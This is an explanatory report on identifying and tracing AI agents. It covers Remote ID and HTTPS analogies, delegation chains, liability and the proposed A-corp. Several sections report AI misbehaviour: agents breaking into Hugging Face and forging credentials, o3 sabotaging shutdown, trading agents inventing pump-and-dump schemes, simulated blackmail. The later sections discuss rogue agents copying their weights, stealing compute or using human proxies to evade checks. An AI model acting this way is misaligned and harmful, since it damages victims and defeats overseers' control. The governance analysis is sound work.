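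By January 2026, five years after issuing the rule, the FAA had built the tool, called DiSCVR. Autonomy Global's article *DiSCVR* describes it as active at 25 of the 78 regional centres through which police are to get access. According to the FAA, most police still have to ask an intermediary to run searches for them. A separate app from the Department of Homeland Security, due in August 2025, had not been delivered when GAO last reported on it.

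DiSCVR also can't detect drones, so somebody has to capture the identifier first. If a search finds no record, the flight may still be legal, because some drones don't need to be registered. The FAA says the main benefit is ruling out drones that need no further investigation. Agent IDs could similarly let a hotel under attack quickly set aside the agents it can identify, leaving fewer to investigate.

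Drone pilots who ignore the Remote ID rule risk fines of up to $27,500, according to Flying's *FAA Remote ID Rule for Drones Takes Full Effect*, but only if someone finds them. Compliance is hard to measure because a receiver can't count drones that don't broadcast. Remote ID also doesn't require a digital signature, so a cheap transmitter can imitate a drone that isn't there.

The FAA proposed that drones also report over the internet, which would have let people look them up from anywhere. It dropped this requirement in the final rule because of unexpected practical difficulties. The remaining system protects pilots' privacy better, since no central service receives a record of every flight, but it is less useful to an investigator who arrives after the drone has left.

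### How HTTPS became normal

No central authority forced websites to adopt HTTPS, the encrypted connection that relies on website certificates. Chan and colleagues attribute its spread to awareness of the security benefits and to pressure from browsers, search engines and other organisations.

Google began ranking HTTPS sites slightly higher in its search results in 2014. In late 2015 Let's Encrypt started issuing free certificates to the public, using software that could obtain and renew them automatically. In 2018 Chrome began to label all sites without HTTPS "Not secure". Firefox users loaded 58% of pages over HTTPS in June 2017 and 81% in February 2020, according to Let's Encrypt.

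Site owners therefore had something to lose without a certificate, and getting one cost them almost nothing. A few browser makers could also reach nearly everyone who used the web. Chan and colleagues imagine something similar for agents, with a certification system that warns others not to deal with agents that lack certain safeguards. But no company has as much influence over the services that agents use as browser makers had over websites.

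Fraudulent sites got certificates too. The owner of an address such as my-bank-login.example can get one whether or not they run a bank. Google said in 2023 that nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, use HTTPS. Google removed the padlock from Chrome's address bar that year because many people thought it meant a site was trustworthy.

The certificates still stopped outsiders from reading or changing the traffic, as they were meant to. But people mistook a secure connection for evidence of an honest owner. A "verified agent" badge could easily mislead people in the same way.

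Checking the owner's legal identity is also less reliable than it sounds, because companies in different states can have the same name. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll spent $177 to register a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtain a certificate in that name. The issuer had to verify the company, and every fact in the certificate was true, but the well-known payments company Stripe is a different company, registered in another state.

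Browser makers have been much stricter with bad issuers than the telephone industry has been with bad signers. In 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, to create false certificates for Google and other sites. Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. Chrome later stopped trusting certificates from Symantec, one of the largest issuers, after years of poor checks. Browser makers could do this because they control which issuers their software accepts and don't depend on issuers' fees.

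### When a seal attracts the wrong websites

The study that found websites with TRUSTe's privacy seal less trustworthy than others is Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009).

Edelman took a list of popular sites from an internet provider's traffic data and compared those with TRUSTe's seal to the rest. He judged their trustworthiness using SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites automatically. For example, it gave a site a new email address and watched for spam, and it downloaded the site's programs and checked them for spyware. By this measure, 5.4% of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

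Edelman argues that sites visitors would otherwise distrust gain the most from a seal, so they have the strongest reason to apply, and they can get one easily if the issuer checks little. Well-known honest sites may not bother. The difference in trustworthiness remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. A rival seal, BBBOnline, had stricter requirements, and sites that held it were slightly more trustworthy than average.

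SiteAdvisor's tests didn't measure everything that TRUSTe certified, and most sites with the seal passed them. But TRUSTe's checks were weak in other ways. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had skipped, more than 1,000 times, the annual review of sites it had already certified.

A voluntary certificate for agents could have the same problem. A little-known deployer that customers distrust would gain more from it than a famous one, so the certifier needs to be willing to reject paying applicants.

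### Which lessons apply to agents?

Judging by the telephone system, vetting companies is more practical than vetting each of their customers. The FCC's database lists 10,872 telephone companies, compared with 471 million retail phone connections. Similarly, a registry could check North's business records and complaint procedures much more thoroughly than it could check each of North's agents. Vetting companies instead of customers doesn't work for people who run agents at home, because the deployer and the customer are the same person.

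Someone also has to be ready to act on the information before a scheme becomes compulsory. In the early years of Remote ID, drones had to broadcast an ID but the police couldn't find out whom to call. Governments will repeat this problem if they require agent IDs before the police can get that information.

Missing IDs are harder to deal with on the web than on the telephone network. The FCC proposes that companies block most unsigned calls on internet-based networks. This is feasible because the rules require a signature for calls from both people and machines. People who visit a hotel's website normally have no comparable ID, so a hotel that blocked every visitor without one would turn away its human customers.

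The cost of starting again also differs. Someone who loses a drone has to buy another, and a telephone company that loses its token has to register again or find a partner. A web address costs a few euros a year, and a new agent session costs almost nothing.

Unlike calls and drones, agents can also be copied and can start sub-agents. A drone stops flying when police seize it, but when a hotel blocks an agent, a copy with the same instructions may already be running elsewhere. A signed call has one starting point and ends when somebody hangs up, whereas an agent's sub-agents can keep running after it stops.

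## Does tracing still work with millions of short-lived agents?

A hotel booking may come from a sub-agent of a sub-agent that stopped running a second later. As agents multiply, investigators have more records to search, longer chains of delegation to follow, and more harms that many agents caused together. Computers can handle the extra records fairly easily. Long chains are a bigger problem because one missing record can keep investigators from identifying the user. Joint harms also raise questions about responsibility that investigators cannot resolve from any record.

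### How many agents are there?

Nobody has a reliable count of AI agents. According to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026), more than half of the traffic reaching sites on its network is automated, and AI agents are the fastest-growing part of it. Fortune (2026) reports that Cloudflare dates bot traffic overtaking human traffic to June 2026, while Thales, a French security company, dates it to 2023. The estimates differ partly because no company can see the whole web.

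Many of these bots are crawlers, not agents that book rooms or send messages. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, found that 52% of the crawler requests Cloudflare could classify in June 2026 collected training data for AI models. Hadfield and colleagues cite a Cloudflare figure that requests from AI agents rose by more than 1,700%, but agents could still account for a small share of traffic. If they made one request in a thousand before an 18-fold increase, they would make fewer than one in fifty after it. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of data from the company Human Security, describes agents' share of traffic in 2025 as tiny despite rapid growth.

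The size of individual swarms is better documented. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents, running at the same time, that took 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents used the message board in the Hugging Face incident.

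### Are there too many records to search?

Reading those 2.7 million messages at 30 seconds each would take one person 22,500 hours, or about eleven years of full-time work. An investigator with an identifier doesn't need to read them all, because a computer can find one entry in a sorted list of a million in about 20 steps, by repeatedly halving the part left to search. A list of a billion entries takes about 30 steps.

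Storage isn't a serious obstacle either. At one kilobyte each, 2.7 million messages would fit on a phone.

Questions that involve many records are harder to answer. An investigator may want to know everything that influenced a booking, including other agents, documents and tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that even one task with dozens of calls, several sub-agents and thousands of documents produces a large network of records, which is hard to query quickly. A hotel therefore can't examine the whole network before it accepts a booking, but an investigator can wait an hour for the answer.

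A deployer could store fewer records by keeping one per session instead of one per message, but it would then have no record of what the agents told each other.

Tracing relies on an agent's records, so a short life alone doesn't prevent it. A deployer can still trace an agent that ran for 20 milliseconds last month.

### How quickly does a trace decay?

Suppose each handover of work from one agent to another leaves a usable link with probability *p*, independently of the other handovers. The probability that all the links in a chain of *n* handovers are usable is then *p*ⁿ.

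| Handovers | *p* = 0.99 | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

A system that keeps 95% of its links sounds reliable, but it loses four in ten of its ten-step chains.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes two measures of how well a system preserves these chains: the share of actions with a complete chain, and the average depth that investigators can recover. The two can give very different impressions. If an investigator starts at the harmful action and works backwards through ten handovers with *p* = 0.95, the average number of links recovered before the first gap is

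```
0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + ... + 0.95¹⁰  =  about 7.6
```

So the investigator recovers about three quarters of the chain on average, but reaches the user at the far end only 60% of the time. An incomplete trace can still help, because an agent halfway along may have run on an account that somebody paid for.

The formula overstates how often chains break by accident, because failures tend to cluster. Suppose 5% of deployers keep no links and the rest keep every link. If all ten handovers take place at one deployer, picked at random, the chain survives 95% of the time. But the formula understates how often chains break in criminal cases, because a scammer can deliberately choose a deployer that keeps no links.

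### What breaks a link?

Links often break where work passes to a second deployer, as with the translation agent in the Lisbon example. According to *AI Identity*, OAuth handles a single delegation well, but no current protocol can prove, after three or four handovers, which person authorised which agent to take which action.

An orchestrator can also break a link by summarising a sub-agent's work. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, warns against logs that reduce this work to "the agent decided X". A reader can't tell from such a log which agent made the decision or on whose authority, even though the log may look complete.

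Copied prompts are harder to track because they pass between agents that didn't start one another. In the mathematics project, OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group of agents, then gave them as prompts to other groups, including the one that solved the problem. A record of which agent started which wouldn't show where those insights came from. This affects who gets credit for a proof and could affect who is liable for a cyberattack.

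When agents share a credential, records of its use don't show which agent used it. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents, notes that without agent identities, companies attribute computing costs to API keys. If 500 agents use the same key, the key can only narrow a search to those 500.

### What can keep the chain together?

One approach is to let sub-agents inherit their parent's identity. In China's split-knowledge system, sub-agents that share their parent's connector also use its key pair, so a user can start a thousand of them without registering each one. He and colleagues acknowledge that signatures from the parent and all its sub-agents are then indistinguishable. These signatures are enough for a hotel seeking compensation from the user, but not for someone trying to find which sub-agent read a malicious web page.

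Another approach is to attach the whole chain to each request. *InterSAGE* does this with an ordered list of credentials, from the first agent to the one doing the work. In *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between agents, the agent that hands over a task and the agent that accepts it both sign a record of the handover. This makes it harder for either agent's company to deny the handover later.

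Carrying the chain helps because the investigator no longer has to collect logs from every deployer. Suppose agents pass on the link at 99% of handovers, and each company can still produce its record later with a probability of 95%. For ten handovers:

```
each deployer keeps its own link:   (0.99 x 0.95)¹⁰   =  about 0.54
the request carries the chain:      0.99¹⁰ x 0.95     =  about 0.86
```

In the second case the hotel's own copy of the request is enough. But every service may learn which companies the user's agents deal with. The chain also leaves out influences such as web pages and messages from unrelated agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that every participant has to add its signature, which is hard to enforce across different companies' systems.

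A third possibility is to give a whole swarm one ID. Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity owned by humans and run by AIs. It would have a digital certificate, and its top AI manager could let subordinate AIs use it for limited purposes. Any action taken with the certificate would legally be the A-corp's. A victim could sue the A-corp without knowing how many AIs had taken part or whether they still existed.

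Outsiders can't tell from a swarm-level ID which agent went wrong, and a hotel that blocks the A-corp blocks all of its agents. The A-corp has to find the faulty agent itself. Arbel and colleagues expect its managers to take that job seriously, since paying damages would use up money the A-corp needs. A deployer could also combine the approaches by showing outsiders a single ID for the swarm and keeping separate instance identifiers in its own logs.

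### When hundreds of agents each do something harmless

Suppose 400 people plan to attend the Lisbon conference. Each person's agent reserves a room with free cancellation at the same hotel, then keeps looking for a better price. The hotel appears full and turns other guests away. At six o'clock all 400 agents cancel.

Agents can cause harm together even when every signature is valid, every chain is complete, and no agent did anything its user wasn't allowed to do. The Gradient Institute (2025) makes the general point that a collection of safe agents isn't necessarily safe.

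IDs could still help the hotel understand what happened. If the 400 agents had a common ancestor, one person probably reserved all the rooms, perhaps to hurt the hotel. If they had different users but the same system identifier, the cause may be the way that system shops for hotels, and the hotel should contact the system's deployer. If they had nothing in common, the reservations may have been a coincidence, and the hotel would do better to charge a deposit than to look for a culprit.

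Tracing each agent back to its user wouldn't be enough to distinguish these cases if the agents had coordinated by exchanging messages. *Auditable Agents* therefore suggests that investigators of joint behaviour need to recover the relevant part of the interaction network rather than a single chain.

### Who pays when several parties' agents were involved?

In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Anita Srinivasan argues that liability rules for AI generally assume one agent, with an identifiable developer and a human who authorised it. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But if agents from three companies cause harm together, the law doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among the companies.

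Older liability rules are also hard to apply. The product liability rules for companies that build products from other companies' parts were written for parts chosen in advance. An orchestrator may choose another company's agent while it is running, so a court would have to decide whether the orchestrator's developer had "assembled" a product whose parts it never selected. The rule that makes employers liable for their employees requires a principal who authorised the action, which can be hard to establish after several handovers.

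Rules for joint wrongdoers seem a better fit, but the court may need to know what each party contributed. Anita Srinivasan therefore proposes mandatory records of every handover, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced.

Even with perfect records, someone has to decide how to divide the loss. Suppose 300 people's agents contributed equally to a loss of 90,000 euros. If each person owes only their own share, the victim has to pursue 300 people for 300 euros each, which would probably cost more than it recovered. If the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, that person pays 300 times their share and has to pursue the other 299 for reimbursement. Anita Srinivasan also suggests presuming that the developer of the orchestrating agent is mainly responsible, unless the developer can show otherwise. This would give the victim one defendant,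 but it wouldn't help the hotel in Lisbon if the 400 agents had no orchestrator.

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) offers a formula that divides responsibility according to how much control each agent passes on. If the first agent passes on 80% of the control and the second passes on half of what it receives, the second and third agents are each responsible for 40%, which leaves 20% with the first. An ID doesn't contain these percentages, so they would have to come from somewhere else, and a court would probably care more about who had been careless.

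*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a more practical rule, the "liability firebreak". At set points in a chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down, or stop and ask the human for new authority. Since an agent normally can't pay damages, the company running it would have to accept the liability. Firebreaks would also make tracing more reliable. If a company accepted liability at every third handover, a victim would need to trace at most three links to find someone to sue, and at *p* = 0.95 would succeed at least 86% of the time.

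### Are teams of agents less careful than single agents?

People in groups sometimes fail to act because each expects somebody else to. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do the same. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep average spending to no more than $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both.

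Either one agent did the whole task, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The researchers tested both arrangements with five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically running each about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models but 1 and 5 points for the remaining two.

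To find out why, the researchers had another AI read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often, and this difference statistically accounted for 84% of the gap across all five models.

The most successful remedies made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and gave it authority to change anyone's code. Naming this safety lead raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification brought the increase to 32 points. Telling *every* coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did having the agents review each other's work.

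The results were weaker on a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation. The gaps were 3 to 17 points, and the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the average gap. A safety lead alone made little difference, though a lead and a specification together helped. The researchers caution that the 84% figure doesn't prove cause and effect, because they assigned the team structures but not the behaviours. They tested only Claude models.

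The study suggests a limit to what agent IDs can do, although it didn't test them. The researchers had a separate transcript for each agent, so they could already tell exactly which agent had done what, but this didn't make the teams any more careful. Giving all nine agents an ID would similarly help an investigator afterwards without making any of them check the finished program. Agents might still behave differently if they knew that somebody would trace their mistakes.

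An ID could, however, record which agent has overall responsibility. A hospital buying the sepsis program could ask for the name of the safety lead and for evidence that that agent had tested the whole program. The record would be useful only if the agent had the authority to fix problems, and a deployer could easily assign the title without granting that authority.

### Do large numbers make IDs more useful or less?

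Suppose a travel company starts 10,000 agents a day and each runs for ten minutes. A hotel that stores their identifiers adds 10,000 entries a day and never sees any of them again. None has a history worth checking, and blocking one has no effect on the next. Since all of them lead back to the same company, the hotel would learn almost as much from the company's name.

Without identifiers, large numbers of agents make it much harder to connect events. If a hotel and a deployer each have 100 unexplained events, an investigator comparing times and wording has up to 10,000 possible pairs to check. With 10,000 events each, there are up to 100 million. A shared identifier lets a computer match the events almost immediately. AI tools can also search for matches without one, but Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the AI investigators in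 that case sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong. Identifiers would make the AI tools' conclusions easier to check.

The argument for IDs is stronger when there are millions of short-lived agents, but mainly for the information their IDs share. As agents multiply, a hotel learns less from a single instance identifier and more from a user, ancestor or model version that several agents have in common. The hotel can store the instance identifiers cheaply and pass them to the deployer when something goes wrong. A deployer improving its records should probably start with handovers to other companies, because it can reconstruct many of the links inside its own systems later but may never recover a handover that neither company recorded.

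## Does an ID still help when the agent is highly capable?

An agent ID works under three assumptions: the agent shows the ID when a service asks for it, the private key stays with its rightful holder, and someone linked to the ID can control what the agent does. These assumptions are reasonable for an assistant that books hotel rooms, but they become less reliable as agents get better at passing for people, breaking into computers and carrying out plans that nobody has checked.

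### Will the agent show an ID?

Someone who runs an agent on a home computer has no deployer to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt. Getting an ID this way would take almost no effort, but some users would still prefer not to have one. Arbel and colleagues point out that even well-meaning people risk liability for their agents' mistakes, which gives them a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace.

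A service can refuse agents without IDs only if it can recognize them as agents, and a capable agent may click, type and pause like a person. The service could ask every visitor for proof, but then people would have to show that they aren't agents, a burden that Hadfield and colleagues want ID systems to keep small.

Some agents may have no human principal, for example if an agent copied itself to a rented server, or if its owner died and a prepaid account kept it running. Hadfield and colleagues warn that such an AI might run itself on poorly monitored infrastructure to avoid detection. If IDs were free, this agent could easily get one, because a service that checks only who controls a web address can't tell whether a human applied.

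A registry that verifies principals would be harder to fool. But an agent with money could pay a student to register it, just as a human scammer could. The police would then find the student, who might not know that the employer was an AI.

### Will the key stay with its holder?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents stole a signing key and forged an administrator's credential during the same incident in which they attacked Hugging Face.

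A similar theft at North would be serious. An agent that could use North's company key could issue itself a credential in North's name, and the credential would pass every signature check at the airline. A stolen key for a02 alone would be less useful, because a02's credential expires at six o'clock. The company key has to last longer, so it needs the most protection. North could keep it in a separate device that signs messages without revealing the key. An intruder might still get the device to sign false credentials, but only until North shut them out.

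The host, meaning whoever runs the computer, can also misuse a key. *VET Your Agent* (2025) notes that several industry schemes for authenticating agents assume an honest host. It proposes linking an agent's declared setup to a verifiable record of what the agent did, so that outsiders can check that the host didn't forge the output. This would help a hotel that deals with an agent on an unknown server, but it wouldn't help if the host was honest and the agent itself was planning something harmful.

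### Can the person behind the ID control the agent?

Arbel and colleagues argue that IDs wouldn't be enough even if every agent showed a genuine one and nobody ever stole a key. They call the link between an AI's actions and a human principal *thin identity*, and compare it to the checks banks make on their customers. They consider thin identity essential, since nobody can sue or prosecute an unknown person, but they think holding the principal liable will often fail to prevent the harm.

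Liability prevents harm by giving people a reason to take precautions. This works only if the principal can predict what the agent might do or watch it closely enough to step in.

The agent's behaviour is hard to predict because its goals come from more than the user's request. According to Arbel and colleagues, they also depend on the model's training data, the rewards it received for good behaviour and for solving problems, the deployer's standing instructions and the agent's situation. Nobody knows exactly how a model will generalise from these influences. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to a puppy that has learned not to urinate in the living room but still does so in the bedroom.

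Watching the agent is possible but takes a lot of time. Someone who asks an agent to organise a poetry reading leaves it to choose the venue and guests and to resolve clashing schedules. The user could approve each choice, but would then save little time. If the agent passes some of the work to sub-agents, the user may never learn that certain choices existed.

Arbel and colleagues cite research in which trading agents, without being asked, developed pump-and-dump schemes, which push up a price to sell at the top. They also cite simulations in which models attempted blackmail. Researchers designed those simulations to create conflicts between a model's goals, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

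If a Walmart employee attacks a customer, the law can punish the employee, whether or not it also holds Walmart liable. The employee knows about the plan in advance and can prevent the attack by not carrying it out. If the law had only thin identity for AI agents, it could hold whoever employs an agent liable but could never punish the agent itself.

This argument somewhat understates what liability for humans can do. Suppose an agent earns a company 50,000 euros a year but causes 80,000 euros of harm to others, and no amount of monitoring would reduce the harm. If the company has to pay for all the harm, whether or not it was careless, it loses 30,000 euros a year and will probably stop using the agent. The company needs only a rough idea of the total harm to make that choice, and doesn't have to predict any particular decision the agent makes.

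However, a company with almost no assets could keep the profits and go bankrupt when the claims arrived. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would charge more for a dangerous agent. Arbel and colleagues add that some principals will be dead, in another country or impossible to find. A single disaster may also be too large for any company or insurer to cover.

### What thick identity would add

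Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to influence AI agents directly, for example by taking away money they need. This requires *thick identity*, which means dividing the many models, instances and sub-agents into lasting units, each with stable, coherent goals.

They illustrate the difficulty with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both are satisfied when either gets what she wants, Anna may confess to everything so that Betty can carry on. To deter them, the law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one agent in the second.

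An AI agent's instance identifier doesn't show whether blocking that instance will stop the pursuit of its goal. Suppose a hotel blocks a04 while twenty copies keep running. If the copies pursue the same goal, the block may matter no more to that goal than losing one of twenty-one tools. If each copy aims only at what it achieves itself, the block ends the pursuit of a04's goal.

There is some evidence that models behave differently when they are told a shutdown would be permanent. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. This increase is only weak evidence about the models' goals, since a change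 in wording can affect behaviour for other reasons.

### How an A-corp would work

The proposed solution is the A-corp, a legal entity that humans would own and AIs would run. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owners would have to disclose who they are, and a sale would take effect only once it was on the public record.

At the start, one or more AIs would receive the A-corp's "owner" key. Whoever holds this key can spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The holder can also issue more limited tokens to other AIs, such as one for purchases of up to $100. A public registry would store the A-corp's public keys and could list what each key permits, so a counterparty could check an agent's authority in a fraction of a second.

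Suppose an A-corp runs the Lisbon conference and a04 has a token that lets it book one room. If a04 tries to book forty rooms, the token check fails and the hotel refuses. If the manager carelessly gave a04 a token for forty, the A-corp owes the hotel for all of them. It can't avoid the bill by arguing that a04 misunderstood its job, because a04 isn't legally separate from the A-corp.

So far this mostly delivers thin identity. The claim about thick identity rests on what Arbel and colleagues call the *resource constraint thesis*. An agent needs resources to achieve any goal, above all computing power, because it can't run without it. A court that takes an A-corp's money therefore makes it harder for the AIs in charge to achieve their goals, even if the court doesn't know what they are.

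The authors expect this pressure to turn each A-corp into something like a single agent in two ways. The first is through incentives. For example, the AI holding the owner key may be trying to book its user a flight to Istanbul, while a copy with a different prompt wants to book one to Copenhagen. If the first AI hands over full control, the copy may spend the money on the wrong flight, and no court will undo the purchase. The first AI is safer letting the copy research taxis to the airport and giving it more authority only if it proves reliable. Broad authority should therefore go only to AIs with very similar goals.

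The other is selection. Some keyholders will misjudge their colleagues, and their A-corps will waste money on conflicting projects, lose lawsuits and eventually be unable to buy computing power. The A-corps that remain will tend to be those whose managers work toward the same goals. This can happen without anyone outside counting the AIs or knowing their goals.

### Would the threat of losing money work?

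Arbel and colleagues argue that a fine can influence an AI agent even if, as one objection goes, AIs don't fear poverty or enjoy wealth. An agent that changes its route when a road is closed is already responding to its circumstances, and a fine similarly makes some of its options worse than others.

That is convincing for an agent that plans ahead and expects to need the money, but less so for one with a ten-minute task, which may have no use for the A-corp's savings afterwards. The long-term managers would have to restrain the short-lived agent, and they face the same monitoring problem as human principals, although they can read much faster.

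The money also ultimately belongs to the human owner. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's might take all the assets as dividends and close the A-corp. They suggest that owners could instead let successful AI managers spend some of the money on the AIs' own goals, as a kind of salary. It is hard to say how many owners would agree to that.

The bigger problem is detection. Suppose an A-corp can gain 30,000 euros from a fraud. If the authorities catch it, it loses that gain and all its other assets:

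```
expected gain = (1 - chance of getting caught) x 30,000
                - chance of getting caught x other assets
```

For an A-corp with 100,000 euros in other assets, the fraud stops being profitable once the chance of getting caught exceeds about 23%. For one with 10,000 euros, the chance has to exceed 75%. A richer A-corp therefore has more reason to behave well, as the authors would expect. But if the managers hide fraud so well that the chance of getting caught is only 5%, the fraud is profitable in both cases. Selection doesn't correct this either, because an A-corp that commits profitable frauds without getting caught will outgrow its honest competitors.

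AI safety researchers also worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. An A-corp might hasten this by helping the AI gather resources. Arbel and colleagues answer that a misaligned AI would seek resources anyway, and that courts can see and seize what it holds through an A-corp. Having a legal way to pursue its goals would also make rebellion relatively less attractive, and other A-corps that profit from trade would have a reason to help stop it. They accept that A-corps can't solve the whole problem, and a court order would do little against an AI that has already moved its money and copies out of reach.

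### What independent critics worry about

Hadfield and colleagues doubt that AI agents need legal personhood to be accountable, because courts can already apply negligence, property and company law to the people who use agents. They also warn that people could escape liability by shifting it to an agent.

For example, if the Lisbon user's own agent mistakenly books forty rooms at 200 euros each, the hotel can try to recover the full 8,000 euros from the user. If an A-corp with 1,000 euros makes the same booking, the hotel may recover only 1,000, even though the registry identifies the owner.

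Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability anyway. They think that it would encourage people to use A-corps, and that making owners pay for harm they couldn't have prevented deters nobody. Courts could still make owners pay if they had put in too little money, mixed the A-corp's money with their own or used the A-corp to hide a fraud. Arbel and colleagues are willing to expand owners' liability, and to remove the limit altogether if necessary. A minimum amount of capital, or compulsory insurance, would probably protect the hotel better than a lawsuit over whether 1,000 euros was too little.

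Hadfield and colleagues also worry that people might instruct agents to gather as much financial power as possible, faster than regulators could follow, and that rogue agents might later do so on their own. They suggest limiting which transactions agents can make and preparing procedures to freeze rogue agents' accounts. An A-corp, by contrast, could keep and reinvest its earnings.

Arbel and colleagues reply that someone will receive the profits from automation, quite possibly a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. Voters could also ban AIs from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only if it had a good record. These measures depend on governments acting before A-corps have enough money to influence them.

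### Where Argentina and Delaware stand

Two governments have proposed letting AIs run companies. Argentina's government sent its bill to Congress on 29 May 2026. The first version would have allowed an "automated company" to operate without any responsible human. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political system.

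In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and colleagues support the idea behind the bill but criticize the bill itself. An automated company would have to put "Automatizada" in its name, which they argue would label the company without restraining it. The company would also have to pay for harm its agents caused, but the bill had no agent registry, keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim might not be able to work out which company's agents were responsible.

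Critics at a Senate hearing in June raised similar concerns about responsibility, as well as concerns about money laundering and jobs, according to Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*. The government's allies revived the committee debate on 11 August, as Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado*. Eight days later they conceded, and Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that every automated company would need a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026).

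The final wording was not settled, and the full Senate was not due to vote before the second week of September. The responsible "person" may be another company, so the change won't necessarily help a victim find a human with money.

Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, is considering a new legal entity for AI agents called an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. The state would first test it in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial under relaxed rules. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, a commentary for Fortune, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a legal form gives victims a defined entity to bring claims against. But the lawyer who drafted most of the bill told Spotlight Delaware that it is also meant to protect owners from liability for what the AI does, which is what worries Hadfield and colleagues.

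The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the Delaware secretary of state who would run the plan, wrote it with John Nay, the founder and head of Norm Ai, the company building it. The draft of 2 June, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), names no sponsor and would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass. It was still a proposal on 27 July, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*. Searches in early December found no later news of either plan.

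### Can an agent do without banks and cloud companies?

Arbel and colleagues argue that IDs can constrain even a rogue agent, because every agent needs computing power and most need money. A rogue agent won't apply for an A-corp or any other ID if it can manage without one, so some people conclude that IDs bind only agents that would have behaved well anyway. But if the companies that supply computing power and money require an ID, an agent has to show one or go without.

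The paper applies this to a model that escapes by secretly copying its own weights to a server. The copied weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and the paper compares them to DNA in a test tube. To run, the model needs computing power, but without an A-corp it is "unbanked". A cloud company would rather sell to an A-corp, which it can sue if the bill goes unpaid.

According to the paper, this preference is unlikely to be enough. Some sellers want anonymous customers, and others would rather not ask who their customers are. People hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it. The law would therefore have to require agents to show credentials for significant transactions and require businesses to check them. A business that didn't check might share liability for any resulting harm. Hadfield and colleagues similarly suggest that agents may need to provide more than an ID before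 they open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials.

Agents have ways around such checks. Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits on payments could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which require no identification and have no way to reverse a payment. They suggest training agents to avoid cryptocurrencies unless a human explicitly tells them otherwise. This could stop an ordinary assistant from using unregulated finance, but an agent that has already escaped its developer's control may ignore its training or run on a model that never had it.

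An agent could also steal computing power. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can break into a company's servers without anyone telling them to. An agent might instead rent computing power through a person who passes the identity check for it.

ID checks could limit how large a rogue operation becomes. A few agents might run on stolen machines for weeks before anyone noticed, but 10,000 capable agents would need so much hardware that its owners would notice the missing capacity and the electricity bill. The agents would have to steal a little computing capacity from each of very many owners, or buy it openly from one of the relatively few companies that sell that much. An ID check at those companies probably can't prevent a rogue agent from existing, but it could make it much harder for a rogue operation to grow. This advantage will shrink if capable models come to need less hardware.

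### Which uses of IDs survive?

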